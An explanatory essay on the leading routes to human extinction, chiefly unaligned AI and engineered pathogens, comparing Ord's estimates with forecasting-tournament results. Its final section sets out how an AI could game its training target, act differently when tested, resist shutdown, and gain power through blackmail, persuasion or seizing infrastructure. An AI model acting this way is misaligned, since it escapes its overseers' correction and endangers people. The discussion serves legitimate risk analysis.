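# Unaligned AI and pathogens as the main routes to human extinction, and how measures against them differ

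## What extinction requires, and how risks to humanity are compared

Human extinction is the death of every human being, so a disaster with survivors does not count, however many people it kills. Over the last few decades, a small academic field has developed to study what could cause it. The candidates include asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and accidents in particle physics. Artificial intelligence (AI) and disease, especially disease that people have deliberately made worse, tend to rank highest. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025) reports that in *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord attributed most of the total risk he estimated to AI beyond human control and much of the rest to engineered pandemics.

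Some authors hold that guarding against AI and pathogens also makes war and coordination failure less likely. In a coordination failure, each party acts reasonably from its own point of view, but all end up worse off than if they had acted together. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that most extinction risk comes from technologies with which one actor could start the disaster, deliberately or by mistake. Protection therefore requires coordinated action, and they think efforts to achieve it make the world more peaceful and stable. If they are right, these side effects strengthen the case for such measures. But a measure could also leave the chance of war unchanged, or raise it.

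Unaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and that they can no longer correct. Ord concentrates on a system that seizes control of the future. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes a passage in which he also names the dangers of people gradually handing power to AI systems and of deliberate misuse of very powerful ones. Misuse falls outside the definition because the system does what its user wants.

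A natural pathogen is a disease-causing organism that arose without deliberate human modification, such as the influenza virus of 1918. Although its origin is natural, its spread depends heavily on human contact and on how people live with their environment, so ÓhÉigeartaigh groups natural pandemics with the threats that human activity causes or shapes, rather than with asteroids and volcanoes. An engineered pathogen is one that somebody has deliberately altered or designed, regardless of whether a terrorist releases it or it escapes from a laboratory.

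### Extinction, existential catastrophe, global catastrophe

Writers use three terms for the worst outcomes and often switch between them. Extinction is the narrowest. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. *What is existential security?* (MichaelA, 2020), an essay on Ord's vocabulary, lists its possible forms as extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia with no way out. A global catastrophe is an event that kills hundreds of millions of people or more, or brings down societies worldwide, but leaves survivors.

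Definitions of a global catastrophe differ. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another that sets it at the death of a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people today. These death thresholds differ by a factor of eighty, so comparing two authors' estimates requires checking which definition each one uses.

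A plague that killed 99 percent of people would leave about 80 million alive, roughly the population of Germany today. This would be a global catastrophe far worse than any in recorded history, but not extinction. Whether it was also an existential catastrophe would depend on what the survivors and their descendants managed to rebuild, which nobody could know for generations.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit used a similar case, in which a nuclear war kills 99 percent of the world's population. Maheshwari retells it in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book. Parfit wanted his readers to see how much worse it would be if the last one percent died too. *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013) summarises his view that the greatest loss in extinction would be the trillions or more of lives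 that could have followed, along with everything those people might have achieved, and that the deaths of those alive at the time would come second. Readers who reject that ranking can still accept the factual point that killing 99 percent of people and killing everyone are different outcomes, with different causes and remedies.

Even careful sources blur the distinction between existential catastrophe and extinction. Ord's best-known figure, one in six for the coming century, is his estimate for existential catastrophe of every kind, which includes unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. But *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, presents it as the chance of human extinction, and 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* gives it as humanity's chance of "being extinguished".

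The wording of the definitions also affects whether human extinction caused by AI counts as an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which Beckstead quotes, covers threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and to its potential for desirable development. An AI system that outlived humanity would also be intelligent and have originated on Earth, so killing every human would count only because of the words about desirable development. Cremer and Kemp criticise such wording in *Democratising Risk*, arguing that the popular definitions assume one contested picture of what the future should be, with the most advanced technology possible and posthuman forms of life. People who do not want that future will disagree about which events would destroy it. Extinction in the plain sense avoids this dispute, since it requires only that no humans are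 left.

### Three phases, three layers of defence

Harmful events with some unprecedented feature happen all the time, but almost none of them could cause human extinction. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three phases: an event starts and does damage, the damage grows to global scale, and the resulting catastrophe reaches everyone. The paper calls the corresponding layers of defence prevention, response and resilience.

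Prevention stops the event from starting. It works better than the news might suggest, because people tend to notice and avoid what harms them, so a dangerous process has to start despite that tendency. It may have no human cause, as with an asteroid. If a small group sets it off, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify it by what the group knew and intended. They call it an unseen risk if the members had no idea of the harm, an accident if they foresaw the possibility but did not intend it, and a malicious risk if they intended it. Where very large numbers of people take part, the corresponding cases are a latent risk, such as asbestos before doctors understood it, a commons risk, in which everyone knows of the damage and nobody stops, and conflict. Commons risks always involve some coordination failure, and wars are somewhat similar, since there is usually an outcome that would suit all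 sides better but that they fail to reach.

Response means acting once the damage is visible but still limited. An asteroid strike leaves no time for this, because its effects are large from the first moment. Other events grow by leverage, in one or two enormous steps, often through a system built to concentrate power. For example, a handful of people in a chain of command could start a nuclear war. Epidemics cascade through many moderate steps, and each step is a chance to intervene. Intervening is harder if the early signs are difficult to recognise, the cascade moves very fast, or governments cannot cooperate.

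Whether a global catastrophe causes extinction depends on humanity's resilience. People live nearly everywhere, and some are out of contact for months or have years of stored food. To kill everyone directly, a catastrophe must be present wherever people could be (ubiquity), travel with them (a vector), or involve an agent that deliberately seeks them out (agency). A catastrophe can also cause extinction indirectly and more slowly, if the environment stops supporting human life or if the survivors lose some capability they need and die out, perhaps centuries later. A disease that killed 99.9999 percent of people would strictly belong with the indirect routes, since about 8,000 people would survive it. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that anything so lethal must have had a way of reaching practically everyone, so the analysis of direct routes still applies.

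They sort several scenarios by these categories, four of which appear here:

| Scenario | Start | Growth | Reaching everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid strike causes years without harvests | Natural | Large at once | Habitat |
| Terrorists release an engineered pathogen | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| A false alarm leads to nuclear war and nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
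| An AI agent, after unforeseen rapid learning, kills people to forestall interference | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues called the AI scenario unseen because in 2020 nobody knew of a learning algorithm that could behave in this way. In 2023 many leading technologists signed an open letter that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A developer who went ahead after that could hardly claim ignorance, so "accident" now seems the better label. This changes how to prevent it, since unseen risks call for horizon scanning, while foreseen accidents call for safety rules, systems that fail harmlessly, and sometimes leaving the technology alone.

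### What the layers multiply to

To cause extinction an event must get past all three layers, so its chance of doing so is a product. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write it as

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the event gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe within some period, g the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, given that it has happened, and e the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction, given that it has come about.

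If, to use invented numbers, hazard A has a c of 20 percent, a g of 10 percent and an e of 1 percent, the chance of extinction is their product, 0.02 percent, or 1 in 5,000. Halving any one factor lowers that chance to 1 in 10,000. This requires a cut of ten percentage points in c, five in g, or half a point in e. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a planner should ask which factor the available money can halve the most times, and should pay little attention to the size of the change in percentage points.

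Hazard B, also invented, has c at 2 percent and both g and e at 50 percent. It is a tenth as likely as A to start, and its chance of becoming a global catastrophe is 1 percent, against 2 percent for A. But its chance of causing extinction is 0.5 percent, 25 times A's. A government would put A first if it ranked the two by the likelihood of global catastrophe, but B first, by a wide margin, if it cared only about extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz believe that real hazards differ in this way, though the invented figures are not evidence for it. They think large epidemics are far more likely to stop at global catastrophe than to go on to extinction, and that the reverse is true of unaligned AI.

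A factor close to 100 percent is usually hard to halve. For example, a large asteroid impact would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so money for that hazard should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food, with little spent on keeping an impact from becoming a global catastrophe. When all three layers of defence have a fair chance of working, the cheap improvements to any one of them soon run out, so a large enough budget should cover them all.

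The product holds for any hazard as long as g and e are the conditional chances just defined, but the numbers are hard to estimate. There are many past catastrophes from which to estimate c and some historical guidance on g, but no human case from which to estimate e. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, such estimates are weak because the events are extremely rare or unprecedented, or because they involve several dangers at once, whose interactions nobody can model with confidence. An estimate can also fall either because the risk itself has fallen or because new evidence shows that it was always lower than thought. Ord draws this distinction for climate change, where cuts in emissions lowered the risk, while evidence that temperatures respond less strongly to emissions than researchers had feared showed that it had been lower all along.

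Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit two further gaps in their method. It divides money between the layers for a given hazard but does not determine how much each hazard should get. It also leaves out interactions. For instance, travel restrictions during a pandemic may slow both the disease and the research that would make it survivable.

### Risk factors, and targeted and broad measures

Interactions matter most when a single condition weakens several layers together. A risk factor is a condition, such as war between great powers, that raises the chance of extinction without directly causing it. *Existential risk factor*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, credits Ord with the term and its opposite, the security factor. If a war raised each of hazard A's three factors by 50%, the chance of extinction would rise to about 3.4 times its former value,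 even though no single layer had come close to collapse.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that even regional wars can hinder the global cooperation on which many defences depend. They illustrate this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two aircraft at an airport crowded with flights diverted by a terrorist attack on another airport. The crowding ruled out the usual precaution of separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Although the attack didn't directly kill anyone in the collision, it removed a layer of defence. A global catastrophe can likewise act as a risk factor if a second disaster strikes before the world has recovered from the first.

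Measures against these risks range from targeted to broad. A targeted measure addresses one source of risk, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can buy the makings of a dangerous virus. A broad measure addresses general conditions such as peace, trust between states or the quality of institutions. The distinction goes back to Beckstead, who gives preventing an asteroid impact as a targeted example and better education for talented young people as a broad one, and places teaching children to be good stewards of the future somewhere between. In a talk from the same year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, he described the choice as one between addressing specific pivotal challenges and improving humanity's general capacity to meet whatever comes.

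"Broad" can mean two things, however. EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* distinguishes the number of steps between a measure and its result from the number of different paths that could lead to that result. Better schooling is broad in both senses. A settlement between two nuclear powers could lower the risk of war in a few steps, and then help against pathogens, AI and nuclear winter by separate paths. Someone who doubts long chains of cause and effect therefore has much more reason to distrust the schooling than the settlement.

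A broad measure for peace makes war less likely if it works. A targeted measure affects the chance of war or coordination failure only as a side effect, and can raise or lower it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect these side effects to be good on the whole, because work on a single danger often leads states to cooperate in that field, and surveillance for pathogens can make governments feel less threatened by bioterrorism. They concede that such effects are less certain, and probably smaller, than those of measures aimed directly at peace. But they think targeted work is generally more neglected and therefore a more promising way to reduce extinction risk.

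## The case that AI and pathogens come first

Ord's *The Precipice* is the main statement of the view that AI and engineered pathogens are the most likely to end humanity. He argues that humanity cannot survive many centuries at the present level of risk. If the risk stayed at his estimate of one in six per century, humanity would have about a 16 percent chance of surviving ten centuries. He expects this period of high risk to be short because people will either reduce the risk or fall victim to it.

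He ranks unaligned AI and pathogens first partly by ruling out the other well-known dangers, which seem either very rare or likely to leave survivors. AI and pathogens could plausibly reach everyone, and both dangers are growing as technology improves.

### Ruling out the other candidates

The best evidence about natural extinction risk is how long humans have survived. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a calculation by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who used the survival record of the genus *Homo* to put the chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. If the chance had been much higher, the genus would probably not have lasted so long. Ord's estimate for all natural risks combined is slightly lower, at 1 in 10,000 per century.

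Seth Baum, another researcher in the field, objects that early humans did not depend on power grids and world trade, so an eruption they survived might do far more damage to a modern society. This is a good reason to expect more global catastrophes than the record suggests, but less reason to expect extinction, since some people today still live much as those early humans did.

Evidence about particular natural hazards also suggests that they are unlikely to cause human extinction. Astronomers have traced the paths of 95 percent of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and the chance that one of that size hits the Earth in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000. Most would be much smaller than the ten-kilometre asteroid that hit 66 million years ago, and some scholars think that a few human populations would survive even an impact like that. Newer evidence makes it unlikely that the Toba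 supereruption, 74,000 years ago, nearly wiped out humanity, though researchers once believed it had. Eruptions of that size occur between once every 60,000 years and once every 6 million years, and volcanologists doubt that a single one could kill everyone.

Humanity's survival record is little guide to the risk from climate change, because the present warming has no precedent in human experience. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, breaks the problem into three steps: how much carbon people emit, how much warming it causes, and how much damage the warming does. Emissions are no longer on the worst of the standard paths, which was the basis for many of the direst predictions. As for warming, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used to say that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by between 1.5 and 4.5°C. That left about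 a one in six chance of more than 4.5°C, and much of the existential risk came from that possibility. The panel has since narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4°C and considers it 95 percent likely that the true value is below 5°C.

The third step is less settled. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions a model in which a carbon dioxide level of 1,300 parts per million breaks up a common type of low cloud and adds another 8°C of warming, though the modellers stress how uncertain this is. Luke Kemp and colleagues call the worst outcomes "dangerously unexplored", which could justify more research into them without being a reason to rank climate change first. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low.

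Nuclear war is the hardest candidate to dismiss, because it could happen tomorrow and could kill most people alive. In the worst scenarios, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and harvests fail. Xia and colleagues estimate that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, which would leave about 3 billion alive. Reisner and colleagues expect less soot and a milder outcome. Ord says he did not rate the risk higher in his book because scientists had found no way for all-out nuclear war, with the arsenals of the time, to cause extinction. He also expects those arsenals to grow, perhaps by a lot, so this part of the argument may not hold for the whole century.

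ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees that a nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly, but says it would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with later threats. Nuclear war is therefore excluded only as a direct cause of extinction, and how much it would raise the risk from other causes remains an open question.

### What pathogens and AI have that the others lack

A nuclear winter or a volcanic ash cloud can starve billions of people, but it cannot follow the survivors to places where they find food. A pathogen can travel with them, though even the worst pandemic might miss a remote island or an uncontacted group in the Amazon. An AI system could hunt down the survivors. *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that this is why forecasters thought AI the most likely cause of extinction.

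The second difference is that people keep improving the relevant technology. No natural disease has come close to killing everyone. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population. Epidemics that arrived with European colonists killed an estimated 90 percent of the indigenous people of the Americas, the worst case on record for whole populations, but even then some people survived. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes how a natural pandemic alone could plausibly cause human extinction. Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics at only 1 in 10,000 over the century, although he admits that past survival is a poor guide to this risk, because air travel has changed how disease spreads and medicine has changed how people fight it.

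Engineered pathogens might be worse than any that nature has produced, and making them takes less and less money, skill and equipment. Very few people want to cause a catastrophe with a biological weapon, but Ord points out that the more people are able to, the more likely it is that one of them also wants to. AI is advancing even faster, and a growing number of leading researchers think that developers could build systems with general, human-level ability within decades or even years. Critics have detailed objections to the claims that such a system would escape control and that a pathogen could reach everyone, but the elimination argument depends only on these two dangers not being ruled out once the others have been.

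The argument also requires a complete list of candidates, and this is its weakest part. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that technologies not yet developed may well be the greatest direct risk of extinction. Ord gives unforeseen dangers of human origin a chance of 1 in 30, the same as engineered pandemics, so the two share second place in his table.

### Ord's figures and his update

Ord's estimates are his own judgements of the chance that each risk will cause an existential catastrophe by about 2120. He puts unaligned AI at 1 in 10, and engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers at 1 in 30 each. He puts other human-made risks, including permanent dystopia and nanotechnology, at 1 in 50 together, and nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 each.

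In Ord's estimates, AI and pandemics account for 13.3 of the 16.7 percentage points of total risk, or 80 percent. But his separate estimates add up to about 19 percent, more than his total, probably because of rounding and because two catastrophes could happen in the same century. AI and pandemics make up 70 percent of that sum. Most of the rest comes from unforeseen and miscellaneous risks, and nuclear war and climate change together make up barely 1 percent of the sum.

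In the caption to his table, Ord warns that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". If his numbers for AI and engineered pandemics were both three times too high and the rest were right, the combined share of those two would fall to about 44 percent of the sum. Engineered pandemics would still be eleven times as likely as nuclear war to cause existential catastrophe. The warning therefore casts doubt on the 80 percent figure but not on Ord's ranking of these dangers.

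*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* questions whether a factor of three is wide enough, since uncertainty of orders of magnitude may be appropriate for events like these. Errors that large could put nuclear war above engineered pandemics. If Ord's figure for engineered pandemics were ten times too high and his figure for nuclear war ten times too low, the corrected figures would be 0.33 percent for pandemics and 1 percent for nuclear war.

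By February 2024 Ord thought that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads was due to expire in two years, and a foundation that had provided about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. He saw no clear direction for the risks from AI and pathogens. In the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists had several vaccines ready within a year, whereas the fastest earlier vaccine had taken ten years. Yet governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and scientists went on making pathogens more dangerous in the laboratory much as before.

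His view of AI was mixed for similar reasons. When he wrote the book, the most advanced systems were game-playing agents trained to win against any opponent. Language models, which learn from human writing and do not pursue goals by nature, had since overtaken them, so the scenario in his book no longer applied directly. He still expected people to turn language models into agents, and developers have since done so, which removes much of the reassurance their design had offered. The largest technology companies had also begun to race each other, while governments had begun to take the danger seriously. He published no new estimates because he had rounded the old ones, mostly to the nearest power of ten, and he thought none had changed that much.

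### Asking more people

One person's judgement is weak support for a ranking, so it helps to compare Ord's with other estimates. Specialists surveyed at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a total risk close to his but differed on its sources. They put the chance of extinction before 2100 at 19 percent, with 5 percent for AI and about 2 percent for pandemics. Those two made up only 37 percent of the total. Most of the total came from various emerging or future technologies.

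In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of 2,778 published AI researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or an equally bad outcome. This result shows that worry about AI extends well beyond a few philosophers, but it cannot show that AI ranks above other dangers. The phrase "equally bad" also includes outcomes that people would survive.

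The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to allow such comparisons. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to roughly two years ahead, and 80 experts on particular dangers or on existential risk in general. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams and tried to persuade each other, with prizes for good written arguments.

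Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay forecasters for accuracy, so the organisers also used what they call reciprocal scoring. Participants guessed what the other participants would forecast, and those who guessed best earned more. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the results as the "gold standard" for estimates of biological catastrophe, but notes that the two groups' forecasts were far apart.

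The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. A disaster with a few thousand survivors would therefore count as extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent.

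| | Ord: existential catastrophe, about 100 years | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | about 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 6% | 1% |
| Share due to AI and pathogens | 80% | 67% | 39% |

The shares in the last row are simple divisions of figures that are not fully comparable. In the experts' column, AI specialists estimated the risk from AI and biologists estimated the risk from pathogens. The superforecasters estimated the total risk in a separate question, and their answer is more than twice the sum of their figures for the individual causes. Medians need not add up, but the superforecasters may also have left room for dangers the organisers did not ask about. If only the named causes count,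 AI and pathogens make up 83 percent of the risk the superforecasters estimated, almost all of it from AI.

### Where the ranking is not shared

AI ranks first in all three columns, but the columns differ on pathogens. The superforecasters thought an engineered pathogen about one-seventh as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, while Ord thought engineered pandemics 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

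It is harder to establish how the experts ranked the risks. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, reports that every group in the tournament, including the specialists, ranked biological risk below both AI and nuclear war. Yet the specialists' median estimates were 1 percent for engineered pathogens and 0.55 percent for nuclear war, which puts pathogens above nuclear war. Only the superforecasters, therefore, clearly disagree with Ord.

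Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the superforecasters put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 4 percent for nuclear war, 2.13 percent for AI, 1 percent for natural pathogens and 0.8 percent for engineered ones. Dividing each extinction figure by the matching catastrophe figure gives a rough estimate of how likely they think each kind of catastrophe is to end in extinction: about 18 percent for AI, 2 percent for nuclear war, 1 percent for engineered pathogens and 0.2 percent for natural ones. They evidently think that AI differs in kind from the other dangers, and that an engineered plague is no more able than a nuclear war to kill the last survivors.

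They also doubt that such a plague will happen at all. Ord gives a 3.3 percent chance that an engineered pandemic permanently wrecks humanity's future, which is four times the chance they give that one kills even a tenth of the population. So an argument about remote islands would settle only part of this dispute. Many participants questioned why any state would want a weapon it could not aim, but most teams expected technology to give more people access to dangerous pathogens.

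Past data made it easier for the experts and superforecasters to agree. The historical record suggests a 20 to 25 percent chance that a natural disease kills more than 1 percent of humanity by 2100. Both groups lowered this figure to account for modern medicine, the experts to 8 percent and the superforecasters to 4 percent. There is no comparable record for engineered pathogens, and the groups' estimates of the chance that these cause extinction differed by a factor of a hundred.

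The two groups agreed fairly well, however, about the specific events that might lead to a biological disaster, such as a laboratory leak or a terrorist attack. Williams suggests that one or both groups may have failed to connect their overall figure with their figures for the separate routes, or that the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system that releases a pathogen. If the first explanation is right, at least one group's overall figure does not follow from that group's own beliefs.

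People who gave lower estimates of the risk did not always give it lower priority. Hadshar reports that when the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these dangers, and only in the final survey. She suggests they otherwise favoured AI because they saw work on it as underfunded compared with work on nuclear risk. People can evidently support much of the practical programme without accepting Ord's numbers.

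### How much the numbers can bear

The highest-ranked dangers have the least evidence behind their estimates. ÓhÉigeartaigh finds that the data on natural hazards are fairly good and show an extremely low risk of extinction, while the data on dangers that people create are much poorer. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who studied engineered pathogens, called the chance that one would be the main cause of extinction "extremely low", though they did not rule it out. Ord's figure for engineered pathogens is 1 in 30. For AI, the estimates that Hadshar collected run from 0.0005 percent to Ord's 10 percent, a factor of 20,000, although their dates and definitions differ somewhat. This is a problem for the argument by elimination, which drops asteroids and volcanoes because scientists have studied them long enough to put an upper bound on the risk. Some of the remaining dangers may rank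 high because nobody has been able to set such a bound for them.

No one has a record of correct forecasts about extinction, either. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such competitions are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term indicators of the long-term outcome are hard to find. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* provided a partial check. It compared participants' answers with events on the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025, covering topics such as bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, so the results don't justify preferring either group's forecasts for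 2100.

Scoring forecasts over a longer period may not help much either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Two people who make the same forecasts up to 2030 will get the same score in 2030, even if they disagree about later years.

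The two groups argued for four months, with money offered for persuading others, and ended with views close to those they started with. Karger and colleagues think this makes more sense if the participants were looking for support for what they already believed than if they were weighing clues impartially, since they were unlikely ever to be embarrassed by being proved wrong on these questions. The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers also gave lower chances of extinction. But Hadshar notes that the superforecasters did better at this because they were good at predicting each other, and they are a small group whose members often discuss forecasts together.

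The panel was small and partly self-selected. The organisers recruited some of the experts through an EA Forum post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, and by approaching organisations that already worked on existential risk. Ord's views are common in the effective altruism movement, and about 42 percent of the experts had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The experts' agreement with Ord is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears.

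The pathogen estimates come from the fewest experts. The organisers asked about extinction from pathogens only in surveys before and after the event, without debate or written reasons, because the tournament's funders feared that open discussion might give somebody dangerous ideas. Fourteen experts on biological risk took part at the start, eight of them graduate students. The 1 percent in the experts' column comes from the seven who answered the final survey.

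Similar doubts apply to the AI panel. *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, who noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also found that many superforecasters took recent progress for hype. That judgement has held up poorly, but it may explain only part of their low figure. Hadshar reports that a later survey asked participants to assume that cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. The higher figures are a better starting point for a reader who expects such systems well before 2070, though the experts' figure is still six times the superforecasters'. When the institute asked some participants again in May 2023,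 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, few wanted to change their answers.

The form of a question can greatly change the answer. In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that people gave chances of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in a million, than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement in a personal capacity, thought that experts with settled views and superforecasters used to probabilities would be less susceptible. That is plausible, but an effect only a thousandth as large would still turn a chance of 3 percent into one of 0.003 percent.

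Ord's 1 in 10 has a further problem, because readers cannot be sure what it covers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists five possibilities:

- a system that does not try to do what its operators want
- one that tries and makes a catastrophic mistake
- one that faithfully serves a malicious operator
- one that serves what humanity thinks it values, when it should value something else
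- systems that do damage indirectly, for example by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers

Ord concentrates on the first. If his figure includes all five, the risk from unaligned AI in the narrow sense must be lower than 1 in 10. If it covers only the first and the others add much risk, his table leaves out a large part of the danger from AI.

Defenders of such estimates accept most of these criticisms but reply that leaving the estimates unstated is worse. Anyone who divides a budget between asteroids, nuclear weapons and AI has already judged their relative importance, and others can challenge that judgement more easily once it is written down. Ezra Karger, who helped to run the tournament, argues in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that people rarely say what beliefs they start from. He says of the experts and superforecasters,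 "They might both be wrong, but we can at least start from here". The essay on Ord's estimates likewise praises his table for helping readers find where they disagree with him, but warns that they may stay too close to his figures.

This argument justifies publishing the numbers but gives little support for combining them into a single answer. A planner who wanted one figure for engineered pathogens might average Ord's 3.3 percent and the superforecasters' 0.01 percent. The ordinary average is about 1.7 percent, higher than every estimate for nuclear war in the table. The geometric average, which gives equal weight to proportional differences, is about 0.18 percent, well below the experts' figure for nuclear war. Whether pathogens rank second would then depend on the choice of formula rather than on any knowledge about pathogens.

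## How unaligned AI could cause extinction, and the objections

The argument behind a figure such as Ord's 1 in 10 for unaligned AI has several steps, which a reader can accept or reject one at a time. The steps show where Ord and a sceptic disagree, which the figure alone does not. First, somebody builds AI systems that plan and act better than people. Second, the systems' goals differ from those their makers intended. Third, the systems seek power, because it helps with almost any goal. Fourth, they gain so much power that nobody can stop them. Finally, people die, either because their deaths serve the systems' goals or as a by-product of something else the systems do.

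Carlsmith (2021) makes a careful version of this argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He gives each step a probability, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on it.

### The steps

Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and their models of the world are accurate enough to include what they would gain from power over people. He sees no reason why progress should stop at the human level. A modern chip can run through two billion cycles a second, compared with at most a few hundred firings for a neuron, and a supercomputer can fill a warehouse rather than having to fit inside a skull.

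Some writers argue that AI cleverer than people could control humanity's fate, just as people control the fate of chimpanzees because they are cleverer. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled their fate. Chimpanzees also did not steer human evolution, whereas people can steer much of an AI system's development.

The second step concerns how well developers can steer the system. With present methods, they search for a system that scores well on some measure of behaviour. They do not set its objectives directly, and they understand them poorly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. Such a mistake is easy to spot, but it would be harder to spot in a system that could tell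 whether it was in training or in use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats this ability as a separate condition of the argument. A system with this ability could behave well for as long as developers were testing it, in which case good test results would be little evidence of how it would behave in use.

Philosophers call the third step instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are as useful for curing cancer as for making paperclips, and a system that is switched off can do neither. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise this argument mathematically in 2021. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten, staying on is the better choice nine times out of ten. The agent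 need not value survival for its own sake, because most of the goals it could have are better served by staying on.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that theorems of this kind do not establish what the argument needs. Showing that an AI would avoid shutdown falls far short of showing that it would disempower all of humanity, and developers do not pick goals at random. Most people would find more money useful, but few rob banks to get it. Even if power is useful to an AI, then, dangerous power-seeking requires something more, such as ambitious, long-term goals, few scruples and little fear of the consequences. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the case for catastrophic risk, likewise expect dangerous power-seeking only under certain assumptions.

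Carlsmith writes that an AI system might gain power by paying, persuading or blackmailing people, by influencing politics, or by developing new technology. Copies of one system might also work together better than any human group. Much of this could be peaceful, since a system can gain influence by selling valuable goods and services. Carlsmith does not assume that a system seeking power would succeed. He thinks it plausible that people will see systems steal money or seize infrastructure, contain the damage, and respond with recalls, laws and treaties, much as several countries turned away from nuclear power after accidents. The response could come too late if AI abilities rise very fast. It could also fail through an ordinary coordination problem, if safe systems cost more or do less than risky ones and cautious developers therefore lose ground to reckless ones.

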